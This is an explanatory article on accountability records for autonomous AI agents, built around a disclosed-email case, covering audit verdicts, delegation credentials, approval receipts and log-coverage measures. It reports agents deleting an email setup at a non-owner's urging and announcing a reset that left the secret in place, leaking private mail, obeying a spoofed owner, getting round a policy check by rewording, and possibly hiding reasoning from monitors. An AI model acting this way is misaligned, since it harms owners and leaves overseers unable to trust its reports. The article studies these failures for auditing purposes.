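# Accountability records for autonomous AI agents, and why they are hard to validate across frameworks

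## What an accountability record is

An accountability record is a structured record of an AI agent's action. An organisation keeps it so that someone outside the organisation can later establish what the agent did, on whose authority, whether the action broke a rule, and who is responsible. An agent here is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, running code, making purchases or sending email. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) defines such a system by its access to tools, persistent memory, multi-step planning and ability to correct itself.

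Agents need accountability records because they have access to tools. A user can at least read a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that acts on a wrong answer changes something in the world, often with nobody watching. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim instalment of the International AI Safety Report, states that after a harm, investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It describes the technical means of doing this as being at an early stage.

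### The disclosed email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case. A company runs an agent that works for a human operator. The agent looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed private data.

An agent uses tool calls to act on anything outside the model. In a tool call, the language model produces a structured request, such as "send this text to this address", and ordinary software carries it out. The software that connects the model to its tools is called an agent framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. These frameworks can usually log a trace, which is the sequence of model calls, tool calls and messages in a run. Engineers read traces mainly to find bugs.

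Real deployments often involve more steps than this, and another case in *Auditable Agents* extends the example. Suppose the company's agent, agent A, delegates the task to agent B. During the run, B selects a third-party skill, a packaged capability written outside the company, and the skill calls an outside service. The service returns sensitive data about a customer, and B copies it into the email. B's log records the call to the service, but it may not record that A started the task or that B chose the skill during the run.

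Ordinary logs can record very little. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, includes sample code for an audit trail. Before an action runs, the code stores the time, the session, the action's name and a marker for the phase. For the email, the entry would show that a send-mail function started at a certain second, but not the recipient, the text or the source of the data, even though the pattern's goals include recording parameters and a link to the triggering request.

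More detailed entries would not solve every problem. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which proposes an audit system for groups of agents and robots, points out that logs made for debugging do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries were made in, or whether any are missing. When someone may be held liable, any entry can be disputed. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events without consistently representing who delegated to whom, what the user intended, or how the authorisation changed.

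An accountability record has to supply these links. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) narrowly defines one as a signed statement that describes one party's part of an agent action. (The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts expire within six months.) Under this definition, the email would produce several records, from the company, whoever runs agent B and perhaps the service, and somebody would have to join them.

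### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often conflate. Accountability is the goal, achieved when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

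In the email case, auditing begins on the morning of the complaint. The company determined how auditable its agent would be much earlier, when it decided what its software would store during a run. Accountability depends on whether the investigator can reach a verdict from that stored record.

The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is almost true by definition given how the paper defines these terms. In practice, a company that starts thinking about evidence only after an incident is usually too late. An investigator cannot recover a field that nobody stored and that left no trace elsewhere, and a signature added to the log after a complaint cannot show that the log was intact before it was signed.

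Monitoring differs from record-keeping in that it means watching an agent as it runs and, where possible, intervening. Bengio and colleagues describe monitors on the hardware, incoming prompts, the model's internal computations, its intermediate written reasoning and its outputs. A monitor on the outgoing email might have detected the private data and stopped the message. The software that intercepts a tool call can also record it, and Nian and colleagues regard such interception as one of the main ways to produce good evidence.

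Monitoring and accountability records differ in who can rely on them. According to *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Mih's own draft, monitoring produces valuable data for observing a system, but a sceptical third party cannot check it independently afterwards. A dashboard might show the company's engineers that an email went out, but omit the approval and the category of data involved, and lack any protection against editing. Better blocking does not remove the need for records, because the email that leads to a complaint is one that the monitor let through.

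Other papers define accountability differently. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses the term to mean keeping decisions and actions attributable, mainly through decision journals, which is closer to what Nian and colleagues call auditability. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, accountability requires a cryptographic signature on every tool action, made with a key tied to the agent's identity. Such a signature would help show that agent B sent the email and that nobody has altered the entry since, but it would not show whether B was allowed to send it.

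### The form of a verdict

What should the investigator be able to write down at the end? Nian and colleagues propose that a defensible audit yields a verdict of the form

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where *s* is the action under audit, *c* the context in which it occurred, *ν* the finding on compliance under a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the supporting record from alteration. Each slot answers a question. The table fills the slots in for the longer version of the email case, with invented details, and gives the loss when a slot is empty.

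| Slot | Auditor's question | Answer for the email | Loss if the slot is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, action | What happened? | Agent B sent this text, containing this customer's data, to this address | The auditor knows that an email went out but cannot tell what it disclosed |
| *c*, context | In what context? | A policy check blocked a first draft, B changed the text, and the operator approved the second version | A clean run looks the same as a retry that got round the block |
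| *ν*, compliance | Did it comply? | Violation: company policy requires a redaction step between fetching customer data and sending external email, and no such step ran | There is a complaint and no finding |
| *r*, responsibility | Who was responsible? | The operator started the task, A delegated it to B, and B used a skill that fetched the data from an outside service | Only B, the immediate executor, is visible |
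| *σ*, integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Signed entries that an outsider can verify | Someone may have rewritten the other four answers |

A log can mention an action and still leave *s* nearly empty. An auditor can reconstruct almost nothing of what the agent did from a log that names every tool call but omits the arguments and results. Nian and colleagues therefore measure whether an entry is present separately from how good it is, for *s* and the other slots.

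The auditor has to derive the compliance slot from the action and the context. The paper restricts this slot to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior user approval. Checking a record against such a rule gives a result of comply, violate or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field the rule mentions is missing from all the relevant entries, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains, because an auditor needs every field the rule mentions to decide it. For example, if the company requires human approval for external email but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the operator approved a particular email.

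The email also shows how much this restriction leaves out. The recipient's complaint is about disclosure, and "do not disclose information that could identify a customer" is a rule about meaning. Nian and colleagues name that rule as one their method cannot yet decide. A company can write a structural substitute, like the redaction rule in the table, but the verdict then applies only to the substitute, and an email could go through the redaction step and still identify someone.

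The responsibility slot has to cover more than a single chain of delegation. Delegation runs from the operator through A to B, which sent the message, but the data came through the skill and the outside service. When an outcome depends jointly on several components like this, the auditor has to recover a branching graph of influences. A record that preserves only the delegation chain will miss the branch that matters most here, which is the path the data took.

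Nian and colleagues argue informally that none of the five slots is redundant, because each can fail while the other four appear to hold. They also argue that no sixth is needed, because the candidates either reduce to one of the five, as timeliness does, or constrain how one gathers evidence, as privacy does. They concede that future agents, such as ones with physical effects, might need more slots.

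The paper treats approvals and the chain of callers as part of each step's context, so authority has no category of its own. Mih and colleagues make authority more prominent by asking whether the agent was permitted to act, which accountable human authorised this exact action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules correctly. In the email case, a standing permission to write to customers would show that the agent was permitted to act, and the operator's approval of the second draft would show which human authorised the email. A company could have either without the other, and the difference matters a lot to an investigator who wants to know how the email got out.

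### Four senses of "responsible"

A filled *r* slot names a set of people and components without implying that any of them deserves blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of "responsible".

An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause of it, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. In the email case, the causally responsible actors are the operator, both agents, the skill, the service, and whoever configured the policy check that let the second draft through. An actor has role-responsibility if it has a task or duty that goes with its role. Agent B had the task of writing the message, and we assume the operator had the task of reading it before approval.

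Moral responsibility requires more than causation. The actor must have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. An operator who approved the draft on a screen that didn't show where the data came from might not meet the foresight condition. Legal liability exposes an actor to punishment or a claim for compensation, and its conditions depend on the branch of law.

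On this account, an AI agent can be responsible only in the sense that it caused something or that it had a task. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also hold that AI systems are not voluntary actors in the moral sense, since they cannot choose not to act as they do. Philosophers give various other reasons for the same conclusion, and the paper takes it as a working assumption. An entry in an accountability record that lists agent B as "responsible" can therefore mean that B caused the disclosure or that B had the task, but blame and liability have to trace back to a person or an institution.

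Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but never sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. The claim that it is necessary is slightly too strong for liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having causally contributed, and Porter and colleagues describe how the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's wrongful act. If the operator approved the email carelessly, the company may have to pay for that carelessness regardless of its own part in the events.

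Du and Chen use separate terms for cause and blame. A party is *involved* if it contributed causally to the outcome, and *culpable* only if it also breached a duty and the breach made a difference. They state that the resulting verdict is meant to inform human and legal judgment, not replace it.

The gap between listing causes and assigning responsibility can be wide. Hu and colleagues consider skills that each pass a safety review but produce a violation when an agent combines them. No review of a single skill could have detected that violation. Even with a complete list of causes, each skill's author can point to a passed review. A better log does not by itself settle whether degrees of responsibility can sensibly be assigned in such a case.

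### Accountability as a relationship

So far, accountability has meant something an auditor can determine, but much of the literature outside computing uses the word for a relationship between parties. Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey that literature in *Designing for Accountable Agents* and find no agreed definition. A review they cite counted 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone. Most conceptions include an account-giver, who has to explain and justify its conduct, and an account-taker, who is entitled to demand the explanation and act on it.

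Cranefield and Oren, following earlier work on public accountability, describe a process in which the account-giver supplies information, then the account-taker questions the account-giver, hears its defence, and passes judgment. The judgment may lead to a sanction, compensation, correction of the error, or a change in procedure to prevent a recurrence.

In the email case, the company is the obvious account-giver, and the account-taker might be the customer whose data got out, or a regulator. The incident also involves smaller accountability relationships, such as those between the operator and a manager, or between the author of the skill and the company. An accountability record is mostly useful at the stage where the account-giver supplies information. It helps somewhat during questioning, because it limits what the company can plausibly claim, but the company has to provide any justification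 itself.

Cranefield and Oren trace these two sides of accountability to separate origins. One is the audit, which checked a steward's accounts against clear standards to verify that they were true and accurate. The other is the Athenian assembly, where officials had to justify their conduct ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Accountability records come from the audit tradition. Many of the questions people would argue about after the email, such as whether the operator's approval was reasonable in the circumstances, are about justifying conduct, as officials did before the assembly.

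In practice, one conception of accountability can be met without the other. Cranefield and Oren report an analysis of public institutions in which access to existing information gives only an opaque kind of transparency. In this analysis, soft accountability starts when someone can demand answers, and hard accountability also requires the power to sanction or compensate. By that standard, a company whose logs filled all five slots but which didn't have to answer to anyone would run auditable agents without being accountable for them. Conversely, a regulator could have full power to question a company but no evidence except the company's word.

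Cranefield and Oren think that software agents should learn to take part in such exchanges and account for their own actions. In their fictional earthquake-relief scenario, a human operator asks a delivery robot why it did not request a fresh aerial map before it ran into an obstacle. The robot cites the rule that prevented the request, and the operator changes the rule. Mih, by contrast, assumes that a verifier must be able to check the record independently of the agent that produced it, because the agent's behaviour depends on a model whose output nobody can reproduce by running it again.

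Both can be right, for different purposes. An agent's explanation may lead to a better rule even if it proves nothing in a dispute. The robot's answer is a poor model of what a language model could offer as proof, because the scenario assumes an agent that can report the rule it actually followed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which feedback on a model's written reasoning may lead it to hide suspicious steps while still producing the undesired output.

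Who holds the record also matters in this relationship, because the party with the log is usually the one that has to answer for the actions it records. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes what happens when one organisation's agent asks another's to take a consequential action. If a record exists at all, one side keeps it and can edit it, and the other side can deny it, so disputes become "my-log-versus-your-log".

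### "Framework" and "validate"

"Framework" has three meanings in this field. An agent framework is software for building and running agents, like LangGraph. Some writers also use "framework" for a record format, which specifies a record's fields, encoding and signatures. Internet-Drafts call this a profile. A governance framework is a law, standard or official guideline that sets duties for those who build or deploy agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the European Union's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

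An agent's software framework, its record format and the rules that apply to it can vary independently. The company might have built agent A with LangGraph and a contractor might have built agent B with CrewAI, yet both agents might write records in the same format. Two agents built on identical software might also use different formats. If the contractor is in another country, the two halves of the incident may fall under different rules.

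Validating a record can mean checking that it is well formed, with the required fields present, a signature that verifies, and references that point to existing records. It can also mean checking that what the record implies about responsibility is correct. Mih divides the auditor's job in a similar way, into a part that a program can carry out mechanically and a part that is "irreducibly semantic", such as judging whether the agent's behaviour matched what the user intended. The draft specifies only the mechanical part and requires people to turn any semantic question into an explicit test before it can affect the result.

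A record can pass one kind of validation and fail the other. Mih and colleagues note that filing a record with an outside register proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, not that the claim is true. In the email case, a set of entries with valid signatures might wrongly identify agent B as the sole source of the disclosure because agent A never recorded an instruction to include the data, while a rough, unsigned log might identify the right party.

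Measuring how often an audit identifies the right party would require incidents in which that party is already known. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet carried out an audit that fills all five slots for one deployed system, and that demonstrating one would require a deployment with known violations.

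## Who acted, and on whose authority

Suppose the log of the disclosed email contains the line "sender: customer-mail agent; authorised: yes". An investigator could read this as recording which agent sent the message, which company runs the agent, what permission the agent held, or whether a person approved this email. These are separate facts, and an investigator may know any one of them without knowing the others.

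### Agent, operator, permission, approval

Identifying the agent takes more than one field. Mih and colleagues require an action record to include a stable identifier for the individual agent instance, separate from the agent's developer and version, its configuration and the accountable operator. If the company runs five copies of agent B, all five share the same developer and version, so those details can't identify which copy acted. The configuration matters because agents with persistent memory change over time, and some rewrite their own instructions. The agent that sent the email may therefore differ from the one the company reviewed.

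The operator in this scheme is the party that runs the agent. In the email case, that is the company, not the employee who set the task, although the original example calls the employee the "human operator".

Permission and approval are easier to confuse, because people call both "authorisation". The draft by Mih and colleagues labels the question of permission CAN and the question of approval WHO. CAN is whether a declared authority issued a limited grant that covers the requested action at the moment of decision, and whether the party relying on the grant accepts it. WHO is which named person, or group of distinct people, authorised this exact action before it ran. A credential that names the person behind it is not enough to answer WHO, because that person may have signed it a week earlier without any particular email in mind.

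### How delegated permission works

Authenticated delegation means giving an agent a permission that others can check. Nian and colleagues describe a proposal by South and colleagues (2025) to do this with signed tokens and machine-readable policies. The draft by Mih and colleagues describes the mechanics of one such credential, a research prototype called MachineMandate. It would work as follows for the email.

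1. An issuer, here the company's authorisation service, signs a short-lived credential that names agent B. The credential lists the allowed actions and any limits, and includes a digest of an agreed description of the action. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from exact bytes, which changes if any byte changes.
2. Agent B presents the credential to the mail system and uses its own key to prove that it is the rightful holder. The proof includes a fresh value chosen by the mail system, so an old presentation is useless to a thief.
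3. The mail system checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. It also checks whether this issuer has the right to grant this kind of permission, because a genuine signature from the wrong department should not count.
4. The mail system rebuilds the description from the request in front of it, computes the digest itself and tests every limit. If any check fails or cannot run, it refuses.

One test case in the draft concerns an invoice payment under a credential with a €500 limit. A request for €250 should pass, and one for €750 should fail only because it exceeds the limit. The €750 request has a valid signature, and its digest matches because the digest in this example does not cover the amount. An investigator who saw only the signature and digest would wrongly conclude that the agent had permission to pay €750. These are expected results for a prototype with synthetic keys, and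 the draft reports no successful trial between independent systems.

These steps cover a single grant. When agent A passes part of its authority to agent B, the mail system also needs A's signature on the new grant and evidence that the company allowed A to delegate. Scope narrows along the chain only if every limit in B's grant is at least as tight as the corresponding limit in A's. For example, if A may write to any customer but may not issue refunds, it could let B write to one customer but could not let B issue refunds. The verifier can't check this from B's credential alone, so it needs every grant back to the company.

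In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a proposal for governing the identities that software uses to act, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains in which trust relationships are rarely verified cryptographically. They also note that separately authorised steps, like separately reviewed skills, can combine into an outcome that no single decision covered. For example, an agent might have permission to fetch customer data and permission to send email, and narrowing each permission would not necessarily stop it from emailing the data.

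A valid credential shows only that agent B had permission at the moment of the check. Mih and colleagues bind a positive result to one request, forbid its reuse for a changed action, and require a new check if the credential or the policy could have changed before the action takes effect. The result still cannot show that the mail system sent the text described in the request. Nian and colleagues make the same criticism of South and colleagues' proposed tokens, which cover authorisation but not the rest of the run.

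### Approval of one exact action

The draft uses an authorisation receipt to answer WHO. A named person signs the exact bytes of one action with a key tied to their device. In the email case, the employee would sign the second draft together with its recipient. If agent B then added a paragraph, the digest would no longer match, so the receipt would not cover the email sent. Where a company requires two approvals, the verifier must also check that two different people signed the same bytes.

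Mih and colleagues distinguish a *verified* receipt from an *accepted* one. A receipt is verified if a mathematical check against a public key shows that the signature is valid and covers the action. It is accepted if the relying party decides to trust the person behind the key. Neither shows that the approval was sufficient. For example, an employee could approve an email with a genuine signature that the company recognises, even though company policy requires a manager to approve such emails.

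The approval must also come before the email is sent. A signature made afterwards is ratification, and the draft requires verifiers to reject it if someone presents it as prior authorisation. A trusted timestamp doesn't prove the order by itself, because it shows when the employee signed but not when the email was sent. The investigator needs either a source that recorded both events or two records that can be reliably placed in order, such as the log entries for both steps in a mail system that sends the email only after receiving the receipt.

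### Measuring broken chains

Even when some actions have perfect receipts, an investigator has to trace the rest back to whoever started them. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record supports this. Each policy-relevant action has a true responsibility chain, which runs from the immediate executor back to the party that started the task. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of these actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain from the record. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chain an auditor can recover, counting from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

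The table applies both to five actions from the email case. The log contents are invented. Agent A's log records the task handover but shares no identifier with agent B's log.

| Action | True chain, executor first | Recoverable from the logs | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A looks up the customer | A, employee | A, employee | 2 of 2 |
| A hands the task to B | A, employee | A, employee | 2 of 2 |
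| The skill calls the outside service | skill, B, A, employee | Nothing, because the log lists B as the caller and omits the skill | 0 of 4 |
| The employee approves the second draft | employee | employee | 1 of 1 |
| B sends the email | B, A, employee | B | 1 of 3 |

Three of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 3/5, or 0.6. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.2, while the true average is 2.4. The score of 0.6 makes this record look better than it is, because the two broken chains belong to the actions that obtained and disclosed the data.

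The two measures also respond differently to repairs. If the company logged the skill but not the link between A and B, the third chain would grow to two links, which would raise depth to 1.6 but leave completeness at 0.6. If it instead added a shared identifier to the two agents' logs, the email's chain would become complete, which would raise depth to 1.6 and completeness to 0.8. Nian and colleagues therefore set a minimum for completeness in their definition of an auditable system and use depth only for diagnosis.

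Existing tools do not yet recover full chains of delegation. Aegis, a firewall for tool calls, works with 14 agent frameworks, and Nian and colleagues use it as evidence that auditing is practical. It records the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain above them.

Both measures require incidents whose true chain is already known. Neither accounts for authority, so a chain counts as complete even if it ends with a person who had no right to give the instruction.

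### From observed behaviour to an account

An investigator inside the company at least knows whose agent it was, but someone outside may have only the agent's behaviour to go on. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. The affected party can see what an agent did but not which account paid for its model, while the vendor that hosts the model can see the account and the model calls but not what the agent did in the world. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nobody attributed it until the two companies connected their investigations.

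One proposed solution is to plant a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, places the marker and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks model vendors to search their logs for the marker within a narrow period around that time. Each vendor either returns a ranked list of matching sessions, each linked to an account, or acts on the accounts itself.

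The simplest marker is a unique string, such as a reference code in a support message. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they had placed in a conversation. Ordinary software can still lose a code before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page. The alternative is a set of content properties, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, which a classifier can recognise after the wording has changed. The authority secretly picks several properties from a long list, and the vendor reports a match when it detects enough of them.

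Chocron and colleagues tested this second kind in three settings: conversations written by a language model, pages from the public web archive Common Crawl, and sessions in which an agent attempted purpose-built hacking exercises. The table gives their results with five planted properties and no attempt at evasion.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
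|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters because a vendor searches many sessions to find one. At these rates, searching 1,000 unrelated sessions of a single type would produce about 15 false matches for conversations, 106 for web sessions or 36 for hacking sessions. A stricter rule for conversations, with nine planted properties and six needed for a match, cut the false-match rate to 0.20% but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. It would still produce about 2,000 false matches in a million unrelated conversations. The paper reasonably presents the output as candidates for review.

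The figures may also be somewhat optimistic. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze, and the error rate for hacking was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. Operators who rewrite everything their agent reads can destroy exact codes. The property-based markers withstood general rewording fairly well, but targeted rewriting by someone who knew the list of properties removed many more of them, especially in conversations.

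The method works only if the vendor keeps logs that link sessions to accounts, searches them honestly and keeps the request secret from the account holder. It doesn't work for agents that run on the operator's own copy of a model. Timing also limits it, because the recipient of the disclosed email would probably have to reply and hope that the agent read the reply, unless the agent had already read some distinctive text that was still in the vendor's logs.

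If successful, the investigator would identify an account, which answers only one of the four questions. The account might belong to the company, to the contractor that built agent B, or to someone whose access key a thief had used. The investigator still wouldn't know what permission the agent had or whether anyone approved the email.

### The deleted email setup

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which responsibility was hard to assign even though everyone knew who owned each agent. The researchers used an agent framework called OpenClaw to give six agents email accounts, chat access, storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. The aim was to show that particular failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

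In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then deleted its local email setup and announced that the reset was complete. The owner found the secret still in the mailbox on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the setup by hand.

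The agent that acted and its owner are easy to identify, but whether the agent had permission is less clear. Ash could delete the setup because it had unrestricted access to the command line. That access is not a limited grant that covers the deletion, and under the rules for CAN, a missing grant means refusal.

A known person approved this exact deletion twice before it happened. If she had signed a receipt, it would have passed verification, and the chain from Ash back to her would have counted as complete. The receipt should still have failed at acceptance, because she had no authority to dispose of the owner's email setup. A record with a field for the approver but none for the approver's authority would make the deletion look properly authorised.

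Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, or the provider, which trained a model open to this kind of pressure. They leave the question open, but who gave the agent unrestricted access is a matter of fact. Their description of the setup lists unrestricted command-line access among the choices made for the project, which suggests that the framework's developers did not make that choice. A record of who set each permission would help settle such disputes.

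The provider's part is harder to see in a log. In another case, an agent called Quinn repeatedly stopped partway through answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers attribute this to the model provider's interface, which cut off the replies and returned only "unknown error". Quinn's log would show an investigator that the task failed, but not that a provider's policy was involved.

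The study also includes a case similar to the disclosed email. An agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox for a fictional owner. It refused when a non-owner asked directly for a social security number, but when he asked for the contents of recent emails, it returned that number along with bank details. Handling mail was Jarvis's job, so its access to the mailbox was valid throughout, but it had no authority to show the mail to this person.

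### What a named owner adds

A company could respond by naming a human owner for every agent before it starts work. The agents in this study had owners, and in at least one case that helped. Ash had published a researcher's name without consent, and the researcher pressed it into a series of concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server. When Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately reversed that decision. A named owner gives an injured party someone to contact and, if the owner controls the agent, someone who can stop it.

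A display name can also misidentify the person giving instructions. In another case, a researcher changed his display name on the chat service to match the owner's. In the channel where Ash had already been suspicious of him, it noticed that his user number had not changed and refused his requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access. A log that stored display names would show the owner ordering the destruction of his agent. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent user number, but note that this works only on one platform and that many settings have no equivalent.

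They argue more broadly that these agents cannot reliably tell whom they serve from whoever happens to be talking to them. An agent's instructions state who its owner is, but the agent cannot verify that a speaker is that person. Naming someone in advance would fix this only if the name came with a key or identifier that the software checks, and with explicit limits on what anyone else may ask for.

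Even then, the owner's name identifies who runs the agent, not who approved a given action. Ash's owner, for example, neither knew about the deletion nor consented to it. Mih and colleagues do not require an answer to every question in every record, and a company is unlikely to obtain a signed approval for each of the many tool calls in a run. For most actions, the accurate entry under WHO will be that nobody specifically approved the action. Entering the owner's name instead would misrepresent general responsibility for the agent as approval of that action.

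## Whether the record covers what happened

An investigator can ask who approved a step only if the log shows that the step took place. Suppose the company's log for the disclosed email shows a customer lookup by agent B, a call to the outside service, and one outgoing message. It leaves out the blocked first draft, B's rewording and the employee's approval. Every entry is true, but a reader would conclude that B wrote a single email and sent it.

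### Four measures of coverage

Nian and colleagues define two measures for the actions in a run and two for the context around them. The action measures cover policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents. S is the set of these actions, and C is the subset for which the log holds at least one field. For an action *a*, N(*a*) is the set of fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect, and R(*a*) is the set of fields the log preserves.

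- *Action coverage* is |C| / |S|, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all.
- *Record fidelity* is the average of |N(*a*) ∩ R(*a*)| / |N(*a*)| over the actions in C. It measures how much of each logged action an auditor can reconstruct.
- *Lifecycle coverage* is the share of the run's phases that the log reveals. A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of one kind, such as a retry, and it counts only if an auditor can infer both that it happened and what kind it was.
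- *Gap burden* is the total size of the phases that the log does not reveal, in steps or in time.

The table applies these measures to the email, using invented log contents. Each action needs four fields: the name of what ran, its inputs, its result and the time.

| Step | Phase | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B queries the customer records | Gathering data | All four |
| 2. The skill calls the outside service | Gathering data | Name, time |
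| 3. B tries to send the first draft | Blocked attempt | None |
| 4. The policy check blocks it | Blocked attempt | None |
| 5. B submits a reworded draft | Retry | None |
| 6. The employee approves it | Approval | None |
| 7. The mail system sends it | Sending | Name, result, time |

The log contains at least some information about three of the seven actions, so action coverage is 3/7, or about 0.43. Record fidelity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75. The log shows two of the five phases, so lifecycle coverage is 0.4. Gap burden is four steps.

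The company could improve this log in two ways. If it completed the three existing entries, fidelity would rise to 1 and the other figures would not change, but the run would still appear to the auditor to have had no block, retry or approval. If the company instead logged only the name and time of all seven actions, both coverage figures would rise to 1 and gap burden would fall to zero, but fidelity would drop to 0.5. The auditor would learn that a check had blocked a draft but not what the draft contained, and so couldn't tell whether B had removed the private data or only disguised it.

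Fidelity can also mislead because it averages only over the actions that appear in the log. Deleting the thin entry for step 2 would raise fidelity from 0.75 to 0.875 but make the log worse. Nian and colleagues guard against this by defining an auditable system as one that meets a separate threshold for each measure, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

Gap burden exists because phases vary in size. A log that covers nine phases out of ten might be missing one step or a thousand. The choice of unit also matters, because the employee's approval counts as one step whether it took three seconds or twenty minutes. An investigator trying to find out whether the employee read the email would want to know how long the approval took.

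Like the two attribution measures, all four require knowing what really happened. An auditor who has only the log can't work out that action coverage is 3/7, because the log doesn't show that there were seven actions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases. If a log has no approval phase, it might mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

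Context also includes the information an agent relied on. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the evidence that supports a decision from the steps that influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. They also point out that different runs can have identical records of supporting evidence. A list of the sources behind each sentence of the email would therefore not show that B had written an earlier version.

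### One missing field

A log can include every tool call and still lack the information the investigator needs. Suppose the company now records every tool call and policy check in full, but its log format has no field for approvals. The table shows the results of checking the email against four invented rules.

| Rule | Fields it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents may call only services on an approved list | Service address | Comply |
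| 2. A redaction step must run between fetching customer data and sending external email | Tool name, data category, recipient, order of steps | Violate |
| 3. An employee must approve external email before it goes out | Recipient, approval, order of steps | Undecidable |
| 4. After a block, an agent may send a new version only with fresh approval | Policy-check result, approval, order of steps | Undecidable |

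Two of the four rules are decidable, so the share of decidable rules, which Nian and colleagues call the structural policy decidability rate, is 0.5. Because one field is missing, the company cannot check the other two rules, both of which concern the employee's part in the incident.

Their Proposition 1 states formally why a missing field makes a rule undecidable, however long the log. Let π be a rule, F(π) the set of fields it requires, and S(π) the steps whose entries could help decide it. Let R(*s*) be the fields about step *s* that an auditor can recover from the log L. If S(π) is not empty, then:

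if some field *f* in F(π) is absent from R(*s*) for every *s* in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the log cannot decide the rule. A log can decide a rule only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include every field the rule requires. The rule requires the field *f*, which cannot be recovered from any of these steps, so the condition fails.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it depends on what counts as a required field. Suppose the company merged rules 2 and 3 into one rule that requires both redaction and approval. The log shows that no redaction step ran, so the email broke the merged rule whether or not anyone approved it. The proposition would still return "undecidable" because the merged rule mentions approval. Companies can avoid this by writing each requirement as a separate rule.

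Rule 3 might still be undecidable when the proposition does not apply, for example if the log recorded approvals for some steps but not for this email. But if the format has an approval field that the software always fills in, and the entry for this email reads "none", the log shows that the company broke rule 3.

The share of decidable rules can be misleading because it counts all rules equally. The company could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding four easily decided rules about which tools an agent may call, but the investigator would still not know whether the employee had approved the email.

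### What agent software stores

Most companies will start with whatever their agent software logs by default. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals or handovers as identifiable phases. They base this partly on Dong, Lu and Zhu's 2024 survey of 17 observability tools, which is old for software that changes so quickly.

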